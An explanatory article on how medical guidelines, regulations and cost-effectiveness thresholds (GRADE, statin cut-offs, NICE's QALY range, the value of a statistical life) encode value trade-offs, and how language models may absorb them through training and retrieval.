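# How AI models inherit value judgements from guidelines, regulations and consensus documents

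## How guidelines and regulations are written, and how models learn from them

Doctors, companies and public officials rely on guidelines, regulations and consensus statements to make decisions. The people who write these documents report facts, such as how often a drug works. They also settle trade-offs, meaning how much of one valued thing to give up for another. For example, they decide how much harm to risk for a benefit, how much to spend on preventing a death, and whose needs come first in a given country. Large language models, AI systems that learn to produce text from very large collections of existing text, take in such documents at several points in their training and use. A model has inherited a trade-off if it applies that trade-off because its source documents did, and would have applied a different one if the documents had.

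*Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes a 14-year-old boy who might be treated with growth hormone. His height has stayed at the 10th percentile, meaning about one in ten boys his age is shorter. In a stimulation test his growth hormone peaks at 8 units. American doctors count a peak above 10 as normal, but in many other countries anything above 7 is normal. He has no known mutation that affects height, and his bones are as mature as expected for his age. Two years of daily injections might add a couple of centimetres to his height or nothing, with a small risk of side effects. Yu and colleagues gave the case to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and told it to answer as the treating physician, as the insurance company and as the boy's parents. GPT-4 recommended treatment when it answered as the physician. According to Harvard Magazine's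 *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025), it gave a scientific rationale for denying treatment when it answered as the insurer.

GPT-4 is an old model, and a single case can only illustrate a question. The opposite answers also came from roles that the researchers had assigned, so they are not evidence of inheritance. What a model recommends without an assigned role is a harder question. Yu and colleagues point out that GPT-4 would have a default answer for this boy too, and that this default would reflect both its training data and how its developers tuned it.

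### Probability, utility and expected utility

Decision analysts would split the disagreement about the boy into probability, which is the chance that an outcome happens, and utility, which is a number for how good or bad that outcome is to a particular person. They calculate the expected utility of an option by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Their rule is to pick the option with the highest total.

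Some invented figures will do as an example. Suppose treatment gives the boy a 50% chance of an extra 2 cm and a 1% chance of a serious side effect. No treatment scores 0. To him the height is worth +10, the two years of injections −3 and the side effect −100:

0.5 × 10 − 3 − 0.01 × 100 = +1

The boy's total for treatment is 0.5 × 10 − 3 − 1 = 1, so treatment comes out ahead. His doctor accepts all of these probabilities but thinks 2 cm is worth only 4 points. Her total is 0.5 × 4 − 3 − 1 = −2, so she advises against treatment. A second doctor shares the boy's utilities but puts the chance of extra height at 30%. His total is 0.3 × 10 − 3 − 1 = −1, so he also advises against it. (With the boy's utilities, the options tie at 40%, which is the boy's decision threshold, the probability above which to act.) The first doctor disagrees with the boy about values and the second about probabilities,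 but this can't be told from their advice alone, which is the same. The same problem arises when someone tries to infer a model's trade-offs from its answers.

Researchers can roughly measure utilities with the standard gamble. A person chooses between living some number of years in impaired health and taking a gamble that gives the same number of years in normal health with probability *p*, or death with probability 1 − *p*. The interviewer varies *p* until the person has no preference. If this happens at *p* = 0.9, the impaired state has a utility of 0.9 for that person, on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for normal health. Interviewing every patient takes too long, so analysts commonly use averages from population surveys, which may differ from an individual's utility.

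### One recommendation, from evidence to vote

Guideline panels mostly argue in words rather than numerical utilities. Many follow GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a method that more than 100 organisations have adopted, according to an editorial in the *United European Gastroenterology Journal*. *Evidence‐to‐Decision Frameworks* (Meneses‐Echavez, Alonso‐Coello and colleagues, 2026) lists the twelve criteria in GRADE's evidence-to-decision framework: the priority of the problem, the size of the desirable effects, the size of the undesirable effects, the certainty of the evidence, how people value the outcomes, the balance of effects, the resources required, the certainty about those resources, cost-effectiveness, equity, acceptability and feasibility. The panel records a judgement on each criterion and then agrees on a recommendation. Organisations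 may merge or skip criteria, and the weight of each depends partly on the panel's perspective.

In December 2025 the World Health Organization (WHO) used this framework for its first guideline on drug treatment of obesity in adults. The guideline covers GLP-1 therapies, which imitate a gut hormone and reduce appetite. Readers can follow the WHO's assessment of one of these drugs, semaglutide, through the form almost line by line.

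The first value judgement came before anyone had reviewed the evidence. WHO staff drew up a list of possible outcomes from those that existing trials had measured, invited additions, and asked the panel to score each from 1 to 9 for importance. Weight had the highest mean score (8.0), followed by quality of life (7.6), adverse events (7.1), major cardiovascular events such as heart attacks (6.9), and death (6.8). These five became the critical outcomes, on which the decision is based. Heart failure (6.2) and sleep apnoea (6.1) were not included. The scores rank relevance to this decision, so they do not mean that the panel valued weight loss above survival, but they do determine what counts as success. Because manufacturers had funded most of the trials, they had some influence on the list from which the panel started.

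A review team then pooled the trials and had to decide how large a difference must be to matter. It used a standard figure for weight, a 5% change. It set a threshold of one percentage point for death and for serious adverse events, and five points for major cardiovascular events, the same as for *non-serious* adverse events. By that standard, a drug that prevented a heart attack or stroke in four of every hundred patients would not make an important difference. These thresholds appear in an annex, among what look like technical details, but they come close to being judgements about how much of one kind of harm is equivalent to another.

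The panel then judged semaglutide's desirable effects "moderate to large", its undesirable effects "small", and the balance in its favour. Nausea, vomiting, constipation or diarrhoea affect up to half of the people who take GLP-1 drugs, though the symptoms typically stop when treatment does. Whether these effects count as small depends on how much a person minds nausea and how much they want to lose weight. The panel noted that people may differ considerably in how they value the outcomes.

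WHO had commissioned no formal review of the economic evidence, so panel members relied on their own knowledge and on a health economist who had joined for the purpose. Some thought that cost-effectiveness probably favoured the drugs, while others thought it probably did not. They also disagreed about whether the drugs would widen or narrow health inequalities, but agreed that treatment was feasible, or probably feasible, in many settings. Price also affected which drugs the recommendation covers. The panel saw only small benefits from liraglutide, an older drug of the same class, but still included it. Among its reasons were that liraglutide is more affordable in many poorer countries and that including it would encourage competition and lower prices. These reasons may be sensible policy, but they are not evidence of how well liraglutide works.

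The WHO panel still had to decide how strong its recommendation should be. The *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline on prevention and treatment* of chronic lung transplant failure sets out GRADE's definitions: "strong" means that all or almost all informed patients would follow the advice, and "conditional" means that most would, but a substantial number would not. Strength is therefore partly a claim about other people's values. Several members of the WHO panel wanted a strong recommendation, but the group settled on a conditional one because of limited long-term data, varying expectations about weight loss, cost and equity. *WHO issues global guideline on the use of GLP-1 medicines*, an announcement from PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, adds that health systems are not ready. If the panel had failed to agree, a 60% majority would have been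 enough. Surgeons preparing a guideline on achalasia, a swallowing disorder, chose 80% in their *EAES Clinical Practice Guideline 2026 Protocol*.

After four meetings, the result was that the drugs "may be used as long-term treatment for obesity".

There is some reason to doubt that another panel would have filled in the form the same way. Neumann, Brignardello-Petersen and colleagues (2016), in *The GRADE evidence-to-decision framework*, collected feedback from the methodologists who had led 15 panels. Six panels had major difficulty judging the size of benefits and harms consistently, and three panels without a health economist struggled to relate cost to benefit. The methodologists all belonged to the GRADE working group and liked the framework overall, which makes their complaints more credible.

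### Consensus statements and regulations

Where evidence is thin, experts often publish a consensus statement instead. *International Consensus on the Diagnosis and Clinical Management of Idiopathic Short Stature* (Linglart, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2026) is one such statement, on marked shortness with no identifiable cause, a condition close to the boy's. A ten-member steering committee drafted statements after a literature search that was not systematic. A separate panel of 22 specialists rated them on a six-point scale, and a statement passed if 70% agreed, even if only "somewhat". Of 49 statements, 26 passed in the first round. The committee revised or dropped the rest, and all 18 that went to a second round passed.

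The definition contains one value judgement. The panel set the cutoff at two standard deviations below average height, which includes about 2.3% of children. Regional groups had used cutoffs as low as 2.5 standard deviations below average, which on a normal curve would include about 0.6%, so the choice nearly quadruples the number of children with the diagnosis. The boy at the 10th percentile falls outside both cutoffs. Another value judgement is in the statement that growth hormone may improve quality of life, which got 82% agreement in the second round even though studies disagree on whether short stature lowers quality of life. Two makers of growth hormone, Novo Nordisk and Ascendis, paid for the project and checked drafts for medical accuracy, though they had no part in its design or in the decision to publish. Eleven of the twelve authors declared ties to drug companies. None of this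 makes the statements wrong, and Linglart and colleagues stress that they are not a formal guideline. But a 70% vote among specialists who treat the condition also reflects those specialists' values.

A regulator that justifies a rule by cost-benefit analysis compares its effects in money. Suppose a limit on a factory pollutant would prevent ten deaths a year and cost industry $80 million a year. The regulator multiplies the deaths by the value of a statistical life, the sum it counts as the benefit of preventing one expected death. If that value is $10 million, the benefit is $100 million and the rule passes, but at $6 million the rule fails on the same toxicological evidence. The regulator must also decide which harms to count, whether to include people in other countries, and how much to discount deaths prevented decades from now. The value of a statistical life is at least a number that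 anyone can dispute, though a factory manager who looks up the limit won't see it. Researchers have tested language models on medical trade-offs far more than on regulatory ones, so it remains largely unknown whether models learn the value a regulator places on a life.

### Where a model meets the documents

A model's developer begins with pre-training, using an enormous amount of text to adjust billions of the model's internal numbers so that it predicts the next word better. WHO's sentence about obesity drugs may appear many times in that text, in news reports and summaries as well as in the guideline, and probably most often without the annex that records how the panel split.

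The next stage is post-training. In one part, people write good answers to sample questions and the model learns to imitate them. In another, people rank several of the model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Few people may be involved. OpenAI used about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, an early model of this type. When a contractor consults a guideline before ranking two answers, the panel's trade-off enters the training again, this time as part of the standard for a good answer.

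Grading can have the same effect. A rubric is a list of criteria with points attached, and one for obesity care might give points for offering a GLP-1 drug to patients above a certain body weight. Developers use rubrics to test finished models and to generate rewards during post-training. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, object that medical AI treats guidelines and regulatory documents as ground truth in this way, even though they are human syntheses.

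Retrieval happens later, when somebody asks a question. Software finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input without changing the model's internal numbers. A different document can then change the answer within seconds, though not always in the expected way. Isaac Kohane, who co-wrote the growth-hormone paper, decided which patient should take priority in 200 pairs of simulated cases and compared his choices with those of three models. Harvard Magazine reports that when he supplied some of his decisions as examples, GPT-4 agreed with him more, but Anthropic's Claude agreed with him less. These were 2024 models, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model adopts whatever it reads.

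Models could pick up three kinds of trade-off by these routes. Risk tolerance is how much chance of harm to accept for a benefit, as when the WHO panel called semaglutide's side effects small. Willingness to pay is the most a decision-maker will spend for one unit of health or safety. The third kind is the priorities of a particular jurisdiction, meaning the territory or population that a body's rules cover. American regulators approved growth hormone for unexplained short stature in 2003, and the European Medicines Agency has not authorised it for that use. South Korea approved it in 2009, but public insurance there did not cover it, according to *Height outcomes in Korean children with idiopathic short stature*. Parents who don't say where they live when they ask a model whether their son should have the injections will get an answer that suits some of these places better than others.

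## Risk tolerance: the cut-off at which a document says to act

The boy in the growth-hormone example had a decision threshold of 40%, meaning the injections were worth it to him if the chance of extra height was above that. Guidelines contain many thresholds like this, usually without the utilities behind them. In 1975 two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, published a formula that connects a threshold to the harms and benefits of treatment. The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out the trade-off that a published threshold implies.

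### From harm and benefit to a threshold

Suppose a doctor has to decide on treatment before knowing whether a patient has a disease, and the probability of disease is *p*. Treatment makes a sick patient better off by an amount *B*, the net benefit. It makes a healthy patient worse off by an amount *H*, the net harm, through side effects, expense and trouble. The doctor should treat when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

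*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

which rearranges to

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

The boy's figures fit if "sick" means that he would respond to the hormone. If he responds, he gains 10 points for height and loses 3 for the injections and 1 for the expected side effects, so *B* is 6. If he doesn't respond, he still loses the 4, so *H* is 4. The threshold is 4 / (4 + 6), or 40%.

At the treatment threshold, the odds of disease, *p* / (1 − *p*), equal *H* / *B*, where *H* is the harm of treating a healthy patient and *B* is the benefit of treating a sick one. A doctor with a 10% threshold therefore acts as if failing to treat a sick patient were nine times as bad as treating a healthy one. A 20% threshold implies that *B* / *H* is four, and a 50% threshold implies that the two errors are equally bad. In 1980 Pauker and Kassirer added the option of a diagnostic test, which produces two thresholds.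 The doctor does nothing below the lower one, tests between the two, and treats without testing above the upper one.

Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin used the same ratio in 2006 to compare diagnostic tests and prediction models. Their method, decision-curve analysis, gives credit for each sick patient that a test finds and subtracts a penalty for each false alarm. The threshold sets the size of the penalty:

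net benefit = true positives / *n* − (false positives / *n*) × *p* / (1 − *p*)

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 are sick. Test A flags 80 of the sick and 200 of the healthy, while test B flags 95 of the sick and 400 of the healthy. At a 10% threshold, a false alarm counts one ninth as much as a case found, and A has the higher net benefit, 0.058 to 0.051. At a 5% threshold, a false alarm counts only one nineteenth as much, and B has the higher net benefit, 0.074 to 0.069. The tests tie at about 7%. Yu and colleagues list this method as an alternative to measuring utilities because analysts can plot net benefit over a range of thresholds without interviewing anyone, but choosing a test still requires choosing a threshold.

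### What a statin cut-off implies

Statins are daily pills that lower cholesterol and so prevent some heart attacks and strokes. When doctors prescribe them to people without heart disease, nobody is sick yet and the drug prevents only a fraction of future events, so the formula needs a small change. Let *r* be a person's chance of an event in the next ten years, and suppose a statin cuts it by a quarter. If an event is as bad as *E*, and ten years of treatment is a burden of *D*, then treatment is worthwhile when

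0.25 × *r* × *E* > *D*

On average, doctors have to treat 40 people with a 10% risk with statins for ten years to prevent one event. They have to treat about 53 people if the risk is 7.5%, and 20 if it is 20%. *A fibrosis-informed refinement of the intermediate-risk stratum for statin allocation* justifies using risk to decide whom to treat on the grounds that statins reduce risk by roughly the same proportion in low-risk and high-risk patients, while the harms are roughly constant in absolute terms and so matter most for the patients who benefit least.

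A panel that recommends statins at a 10% ten-year risk is treating the burden of taking them for ten years as no more than one fortieth as bad as a heart attack or stroke. Lowering the cut-off to 7.5% reduces that limit to one fifty-third. For people at the cut-off, it also raises the number of pills taken to prevent one event from about 146,000 to about 195,000. Patients may accept both cut-offs or neither, depending on how much they mind taking a daily pill or being a patient. A larger trial would measure the benefit more precisely but couldn't determine how much burden is acceptable.

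The US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel that grades preventive care, used both numbers in *Statin Use for the Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease in Adults* (2022). It recommends a statin for adults aged 40 to 75 who have at least one risk factor, such as smoking or high blood pressure, and a ten-year risk of 10% or more. Between 7.5% and 10%, it advises doctors to offer one selectively, depending on how the patient weighs the benefit against the "harms and inconvenience of taking a daily medication". The Task Force therefore made the trade-off itself at one in 40 and left it to patients between one in 40 and one in 53. The trials it pooled showed a 28% reduction in cardiovascular events, close to the quarter assumed here. They showed no overall increase in muscle pain or diabetes, though one trial of a high-intensity statin found more diabetes. On that reading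 of the evidence, inconvenience makes up much of *D*.

### New cut-offs and a new calculator

*Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, by Khan and Eaton, summarises the new cut-offs that the American College of Cardiology, the American Heart Association and other societies published in March 2026. Doctors should recommend treatment at a ten-year risk of 5% or more. Treatment is "reasonable" from 3% to 5%, after a discussion with the patient. It is also reasonable for some people aged 30 to 59 whose ten-year risk is below 3%, if their 30-year risk is at least 10% or their LDL cholesterol is between 160 and 189 mg/dL.

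The full document, *2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (Blumenthal and colleagues, 2026), explains unusually clearly where the 3% came from. The panel compared the number of people doctors must treat to prevent one cardiovascular event with the number they must treat to cause one new case of diabetes. Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026), a pocket edition, prints the inputs. A moderate-intensity statin cuts events by 35% and causes one case of diabetes per 100 people over ten years. If *r* is the ten-year risk of a cardiovascular event, the two numbers are equal when 0.35 × *r* = 0.01, which gives a risk of 2.9%. For a high-intensity statin, which cuts events by 45% and causes one case per 33 people, Guideline Central puts this risk at about 7%.

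This calculation gives one new diagnosis of diabetes the same weight as one heart attack, stroke or coronary death. Blumenthal and colleagues acknowledge that the outcomes are "not equivalent" in severity. If an event is five times as bad as diabetes, and diabetes is the only harm, the break-even risk falls to about 0.6%. But the calculation also leaves out the burden of taking a daily pill, and counting it would raise the break-even risk. Someone who thinks an event is five times as bad as diabetes, and ten years of pills about 1/120 as bad as an event, would get a break-even risk of 3% again. The cut-off therefore fits at least two quite different sets of values, and nobody could tell from the number alone which the panel held. The average also hides a difference between patients. Almost everyone who develops diabetes on a statin already had prediabetes, so this harm is unlikely for someone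 with normal blood sugar.

When the societies lowered the cut-off from 7.5% to 5%, they also changed the risk calculator, so the lower cut-off does not by itself show a greater willingness to treat. The old calculator, the Pooled Cohort Equations, was based on about 25,000 people, some of them born before 1930. The new one, PREVENT, was based on more than three million and gives estimates 40% to 50% lower for the same person. *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* (Diao, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of the two changes using data from 24,199 participants in a national health survey. Switching to PREVENT and keeping the 7.5% cut-off would have removed 10.4 million American adults from the group who take a statin or should be offered one. Lowering the cut-off to 5% put back 7.4 million, so the two changes together reduced the group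 by 3.0 million.

The 30-year rule does change the trade-off. Diao and colleagues estimate that including it and the other "reasonable" criteria adds 20.8 million people to the group. In *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026), the American College of Cardiology reports a separate analysis that estimates an increase of nearly 25 million. If a statin cut a 10% thirty-year risk by a quarter, doctors would still treat 40 people for each event avoided, but for thirty years instead of ten, which is about 438,000 pills. Longer treatment may prevent a larger share of events, and the panel argues for starting early because it reduces lifetime exposure to cholesterol.

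The old calculator also makes it harder to infer values from the old cut-off. If it overstated risk by as much as PREVENT suggests, people with a score of 7.5% had a true risk of around 4%, and doctors were treating roughly 90 to 110 of them per event avoided, not 53. The 2013 cholesterol guideline also put the break-even point at 3%, but told doctors to start considering statins at a score of 5% in case the calculator overstated risk.

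A language model's training data probably contains far more about the old 7.5% cut-off than about the new ones, so the model could wrongly apply 7.5% to a PREVENT score. It would then recommend treatment only at a risk that the old calculator would have put at 12.5% to 15%. No panel chose that trade-off, which would result from combining one document's cut-off with another's calculator.

### Cut-offs that do not come from a trade-off

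Inferring values from a cut-off assumes that somebody weighed harm against benefit, but often there were other reasons for the number. One reason Blumenthal and colleagues give for 3% is continuity. Among 70 million adults whose treatment depends on their risk score, 26 million would be considered for a statin using the old calculator with a 5% cut-off, and 25 million using PREVENT with a 3% cut-off. Keeping the number of people steady spares clinics and patients some upheaval, but it also preserves whatever trade-off the earlier panel made, including any mistake in it.

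Recommendations based on trial entry criteria are more misleading as evidence of values. The USPSTF requires at least one risk factor partly because the statin trials enrolled people who had one. A 70-year-old man can reach a 10% risk mostly through age, and if he has no other risk factor the recommendation does not cover him. That does not mean the Task Force cares less about his heart attack. The Task Force also makes no recommendation for people over 75 because it found too little evidence. This reflects its standard of proof, which is itself partly a value judgement, rather than a low value on their lives. The 2018 American guideline had no risk-based cut-off for people over 75 either. The 2026 guideline applies PREVENT up to 79, and Diao and colleagues estimate that this adds 2.1 million people aged 76 to 79. Someone who inferred values from the cut-offs alone might mistake this change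 for a sharp rise in American cardiologists' concern for people of that age.

A rounded threshold is easier to interpret than a compromise. If a panel would have rounded anything between 7.5% and 12.5% to 10%, its choice still shows that it accepts treating somewhere between 32 and 53 people per event avoided, which rules out many other trade-offs. But if half the members want 5% and half want 15%, they may settle on 10%, which reflects a trade-off that none of them would make. In a publicly funded system, cost per QALY may determine the threshold instead of side effects.

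Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by measuring preferences first and then calculating the cut-off. Henock Yebyo and colleagues at the University of Zurich did this for statins in 2018. Healio's *Statins may be overprescribed* (2018) quotes their complaint that how guideline authors weighed harms against benefits was "often unclear". According to I.M. Matters (2018), a publication of the American College of Physicians, they combined trial results and observational studies with a survey of how people rate heart disease against muscle damage, liver problems and diabetes. They then looked for the risk at which a statin had at least a 60% probability of doing more good than harm. That risk was 14% for men aged 40 to 44 and 21% for men aged 70 to 75, well above the 7.5% to 10% in guidelines at the time. *Statins for primary prevention of cardiovascular events in people with HIV* used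 real-world patient data and found an average threshold of 13.8%, with lower thresholds for people who cared more about avoiding heart disease.

These higher figures show how far a cut-off can move when the weights come from a survey of preferences, but they don't prove that the guideline panels ignored patients' values. Someone had to choose the 60% requirement, and part of the gap is a disagreement about facts. The Zurich team counted harms from observational studies, including muscle damage, which the USPSTF did not find in its pooled trials.

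### Acceptable risk in regulation

Regulators of pollution and workplace safety use cut-offs too. When the US Environmental Protection Agency cleans up contaminated land, it generally aims to bring a highly exposed person's added lifetime risk of cancer to between one in a million and one in ten thousand. If 50,000 people each faced that added risk, the expected number of extra cancers would be 0.05 at the low end of the range and five at the high end.

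Suppose it would cost $50 million to go from the lenient end of that range to the strict end. That is about $10 million per cancer prevented if 50,000 people are exposed, and about $1 billion if 500 are. A fixed limit on individual risk therefore implies a price per cancer prevented that varies from site to site. It expresses a judgement about how much risk anyone may have to bear for other people's convenience, however few neighbours share it, rather than a single exchange rate between money and health. The figure of one in a million is also somewhat arbitrary, like other round numbers. In 1973 the Food and Drug Administration proposed a limit of one in 100 million for residues of animal drugs in meat, and in 1977 it settled on one in a million.

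British safety law requires employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", which regulators usually express as "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In a 1949 case about a collapsed mine roadway, the Court of Appeal explained that an employer may stop only when the cost of a further precaution is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. A precaution with a benefit worth £100,000 may therefore be compulsory at a cost of £200,000, though an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it. The rule is deliberately weighted towards safety, but the law does not fix the ratio of cost to benefit above which a precaution stops being compulsory.

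The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, also has outer limits for ALARP. It treats an annual risk of death of one in 1,000 as about the most that workers should face, and one in 10,000 as the most for the public. It regards a risk below one in a million a year as broadly acceptable. This "one in a million" is an annual risk of death, while the American one is a lifetime risk of cancer. Over 70 years the British figure adds up to about one in 14,000, near the lenient end of the American range. A model that confused the two would be wrong by a factor of about 70. Researchers have barely tested models on regulatory figures like these.

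### How closely models reproduce preventive-care recommendations

The broadest medical test is by Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026), in *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models’ Responses to Preventive Care Queries*. They took all 142 recommendations on the USPSTF's website in May 2025 and had a model turn each into a question from an imaginary patient, such as a 70-year-old former smoker asking about screening for a swollen aorta. They put the questions to 28 models in 2025 and ten in 2026, 35 different models in all. GPT-4.1 mini, one of the models tested in 2025, also served as the judge in both years. It assessed twice whether each answer matched the recommendation, and the main results include only the answers on which its two verdicts agreed. (Its verdicts usually did agree, but a model can repeat its own mistakes.)

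The best model in 2025 matched the Task Force in 67% of cases. In 2026 the best was Claude Opus 4.8, with 88%, and the worst matched 50%. The wording of the question changed the results. GPT-5.5 matched 81% of the time when the patient promised to treat the advice as hypothetical, 88% without that promise, and 96% with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. It gave the correct letter grade for 134 of the 142 recommendations when asked only to assign the Task Force's grade.

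Agreement varied a great deal by grade. These figures pool all the models in each year:

| USPSTF grade | Meaning | Recommendations | Match in 2025 | Match in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Recommended, substantial benefit | 14 | 85% | 93% |
| B | Recommended, moderate benefit or more | 40 | 73% | 84% |
| C | Offer selectively, small benefit | 8 | 92% | 95% |
| D | Recommended against | 22 | 62% | 83% |
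| I | Insufficient evidence | 58 | 28% | 41% |

The high score for grade C should be read with caution, because models tend to discuss both sides and send the patient to a doctor, which is what a C grade calls for. In the main 2026 test, the judging model classed 85% of answers as equivocal or as advice to find out more. The score for grade I may be low because models were also trained on documents from other bodies, which sometimes make a recommendation where the Task Force finds too little evidence to judge. This is only a guess. From an automated analysis of the answers, Johnson and Gaissmaier concluded instead that mismatches came mainly from models avoiding definite statements.

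The study has a larger gap on risk tolerance because every imaginary patient belonged to the group that the recommendation covered. A model that recommended statins to every adult would match the Task Force perfectly on patients above 10% risk, and the study would not show what it recommends to a patient at 6%. Estimating a model's own cost ratio would require testing it on the same patient at many levels of risk.

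Avnat, Yanko and colleagues (2026) looked at priorities instead of cut-offs in *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*. They repeated a survey in which 137 American doctors had rated a dozen or so preventive services for two invented patients, once with a 40-minute visit and once with five minutes for prevention. Seven models, including GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1, answered in the roles of 137 simulated doctors. The models' rankings correlated closely with the real doctors' (0.83 on average, where 1 is a perfect match). Agreement was 94% on services that at least three quarters or at most one quarter of the real doctors prioritised, but 21% on services that divided them. In this last group, 38% of the real doctors gave high priority to advice on diet, exercise or weight, compared with 9% of the simulated ones.

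The models' answers also varied less than the doctors' did, even though the simulated doctors differed in age, sex and type of practice. A patient who consults several real doctors about a borderline decision will probably hear more than one view on whether acting is worthwhile, but Avnat and colleagues' results suggest that asking a model several times is more likely to produce the same view.

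## Willingness to pay: the price a document puts on health and safety

Statins are cheap, so a panel can choose a risk cut-off for them without worrying much about cost. But a health service that buys a drug costing thousands of pounds a year has less to spend on other patients. Health economists compare a treatment's added cost with the health it adds, which they usually measure in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year in full health or the equivalent, such as two years at a utility of 0.5.

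Suppose a new drug raises a patient's utility from 0.7 to 0.8 for three years and costs £9,000 more than the existing treatment. It adds 0.3 QALY, so the cost per QALY gained is £9,000 / 0.3, or £30,000. Whether that is good value depends on the health service's willingness to pay for one QALY. Economists often express the answer as a sum of money:

net monetary benefit = willingness to pay × QALYs gained − added cost

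At a willingness to pay of £35,000, the drug's net monetary benefit is £10,500 − £9,000 = £1,500, so the health service should buy it. With the same clinical facts but a willingness to pay of £25,000, the net monetary benefit is £7,500 − £9,000 = −£1,500, so the health service should not buy the drug.

### England's range and how it changed

Those two figures are the ends of the range that England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, or NICE, has applied to new medicines since April 2026. The range used to be £20,000 to £30,000. DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) explains how the old one worked. A drug normally had to cost less than £20,000 per QALY. Between the two figures, committees also considered factors such as uncertainty and innovation, and above £30,000 a drug was not cost-effective. The invented drug would have been at the very top of the old range,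 and it is in the middle of the new one. Committees also have some discretion within the range and beyond it, as *NICE committee decisions and reasoning around acceptable ICERs* points out. (An ICER, or incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, is the added cost per QALY gained.)

The government confirmed the change in December 2025 as part of a deal that protected British drug exports from American tariffs, not in response to new evidence about any drug. In January, NICE (2026) explained that it could not apply the new range until the Secretary of State directed it to. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026), a consultation on giving ministers that power, calls the threshold "a matter of public policy" and argues that it should be able to reflect "industrial policy objectives, economic growth and investment". An elected government can reasonably hold that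 view, but it means "cost-effective" is not a purely medical finding. NICE expects the higher range to add three to five medicines a year to the 70 or so it already recommends.

Other parts of the calculation contain value judgements. NICE multiplies the QALYs gained by 1.2 or 1.7 for severe diseases, according to *Benchmarking the UK’s cost-effectiveness threshold* by the ABPI, the British drug industry's trade body. With a weight of 1.7, the invented drug's 0.3 QALY counts as 0.51, and its cost per QALY falls to about £17,600. For ultra-rare diseases, the threshold is between £100,000 and £300,000.

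A drug's QALY gain can also change with the method used to measure it. NICE prefers to get utilities from a questionnaire on which people rate their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. A survey of the general public supplies a value for each combination of answers. Lamb (2026), writing for the ABPI in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, describes NICE's switch to a newer version of the questionnaire with new public values, and warns that it could restrict access to drugs that improve quality of life without extending survival. If the new values cut the invented drug's benefit from 0.3 to 0.25 QALY, its cost per QALY would rise to £36,000, just above the new range, although patients would feel no different.

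### Other countries' prices

Dutch authorities vary the price with the burden of disease. *What Value Do Dutch Citizens Place on Health Interventions* (Meulman, Rotteveel and colleagues, 2026) gives a reference value of €20,000 per QALY for patients with a low burden and €80,000 for those with a high one. A recent recommendation sets a uniform €50,000 for prevention.

The US Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the public insurer for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers. A common objection to QALYs is that they put a lower value on extending the life of a disabled person. Ten extra years at a utility of 0.6 count as six QALYs, compared with ten for the same period in full health.

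The US Preventive Services Task Force says that it does not consider cost when it grades a service. Its grades still affect spending, because the Affordable Care Act requires most private insurers to cover services with an A or B grade at no charge to the patient. Insurers must pay whether a service costs $50 or $20,000, and they recover the money through premiums. By ignoring cost, the panel therefore acts as if willingness to pay had no upper limit, at least until another body objects to the expense.

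### How the price disappears from view

NICE's committee papers on the hypothetical drug would contain its cost, the utilities and the range. The published guidance would begin with the verdict, "recommended" or "not recommended", and hospital drug lists, patient leaflets and news stories would mostly repeat the verdict alone. Their readers can't tell whether NICE rejected a drug because it doesn't work or because it costs too much.

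If a discount from the manufacturer cuts the added cost from £9,000 to £7,000, the cost per QALY falls to about £23,300, and the treatment can go from "not recommended" to "recommended" without any change in how patients respond. Manufacturers often agree such discounts with the NHS in confidence, so even a reader who finds the committee papers may be unable to repeat the calculation.

NICE does not apply the new range to past decisions or routinely reconsider its refusals, though a company can request a new appraisal if it has a good reason. A drug that NICE turned down in 2025 at £32,000 per QALY may still be "not recommended", while a new drug with the same cost per QALY gets approval. When the new range came in, it applied only to technology appraisals, NICE's assessments of particular medicines and devices, and not to its clinical guidelines.

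A language model trained on this material would see verdicts that committees reached at different prices, mostly without the prices. It might then tell a patient in Ohio that a drug is "not recommended", when the reason was the NHS budget. (Whether a national price should bind a person who can pay privately is a separate question.)

### The value of a statistical life

Regulators of transport and pollution usually count deaths instead of QALYs. They derive the value of a statistical life from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists either ask people about such choices or infer the amount from wages, since dangerous jobs tend to pay more.

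The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at $13.7 million for analyses with a 2024 base year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) starts from $7.4 million in 2006 dollars and adjusts it to the year of the analysis. Britain's Department for Transport uses somewhat more than £2 million. A road barrier that costs $6 million for each death it prevents would therefore pass a cost-benefit test in the United States but fail one in Britain.

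The research estimates behind such figures can more than double depending on the method used. Schlander, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Are Commonly Used Cost-Effectiveness Thresholds Too Low?*, collected 156 studies and converted their results into the value of one year of life. The median was €168,367 overall, €274,625 in studies of wages and €113,246 in surveys that asked people directly what they would pay.

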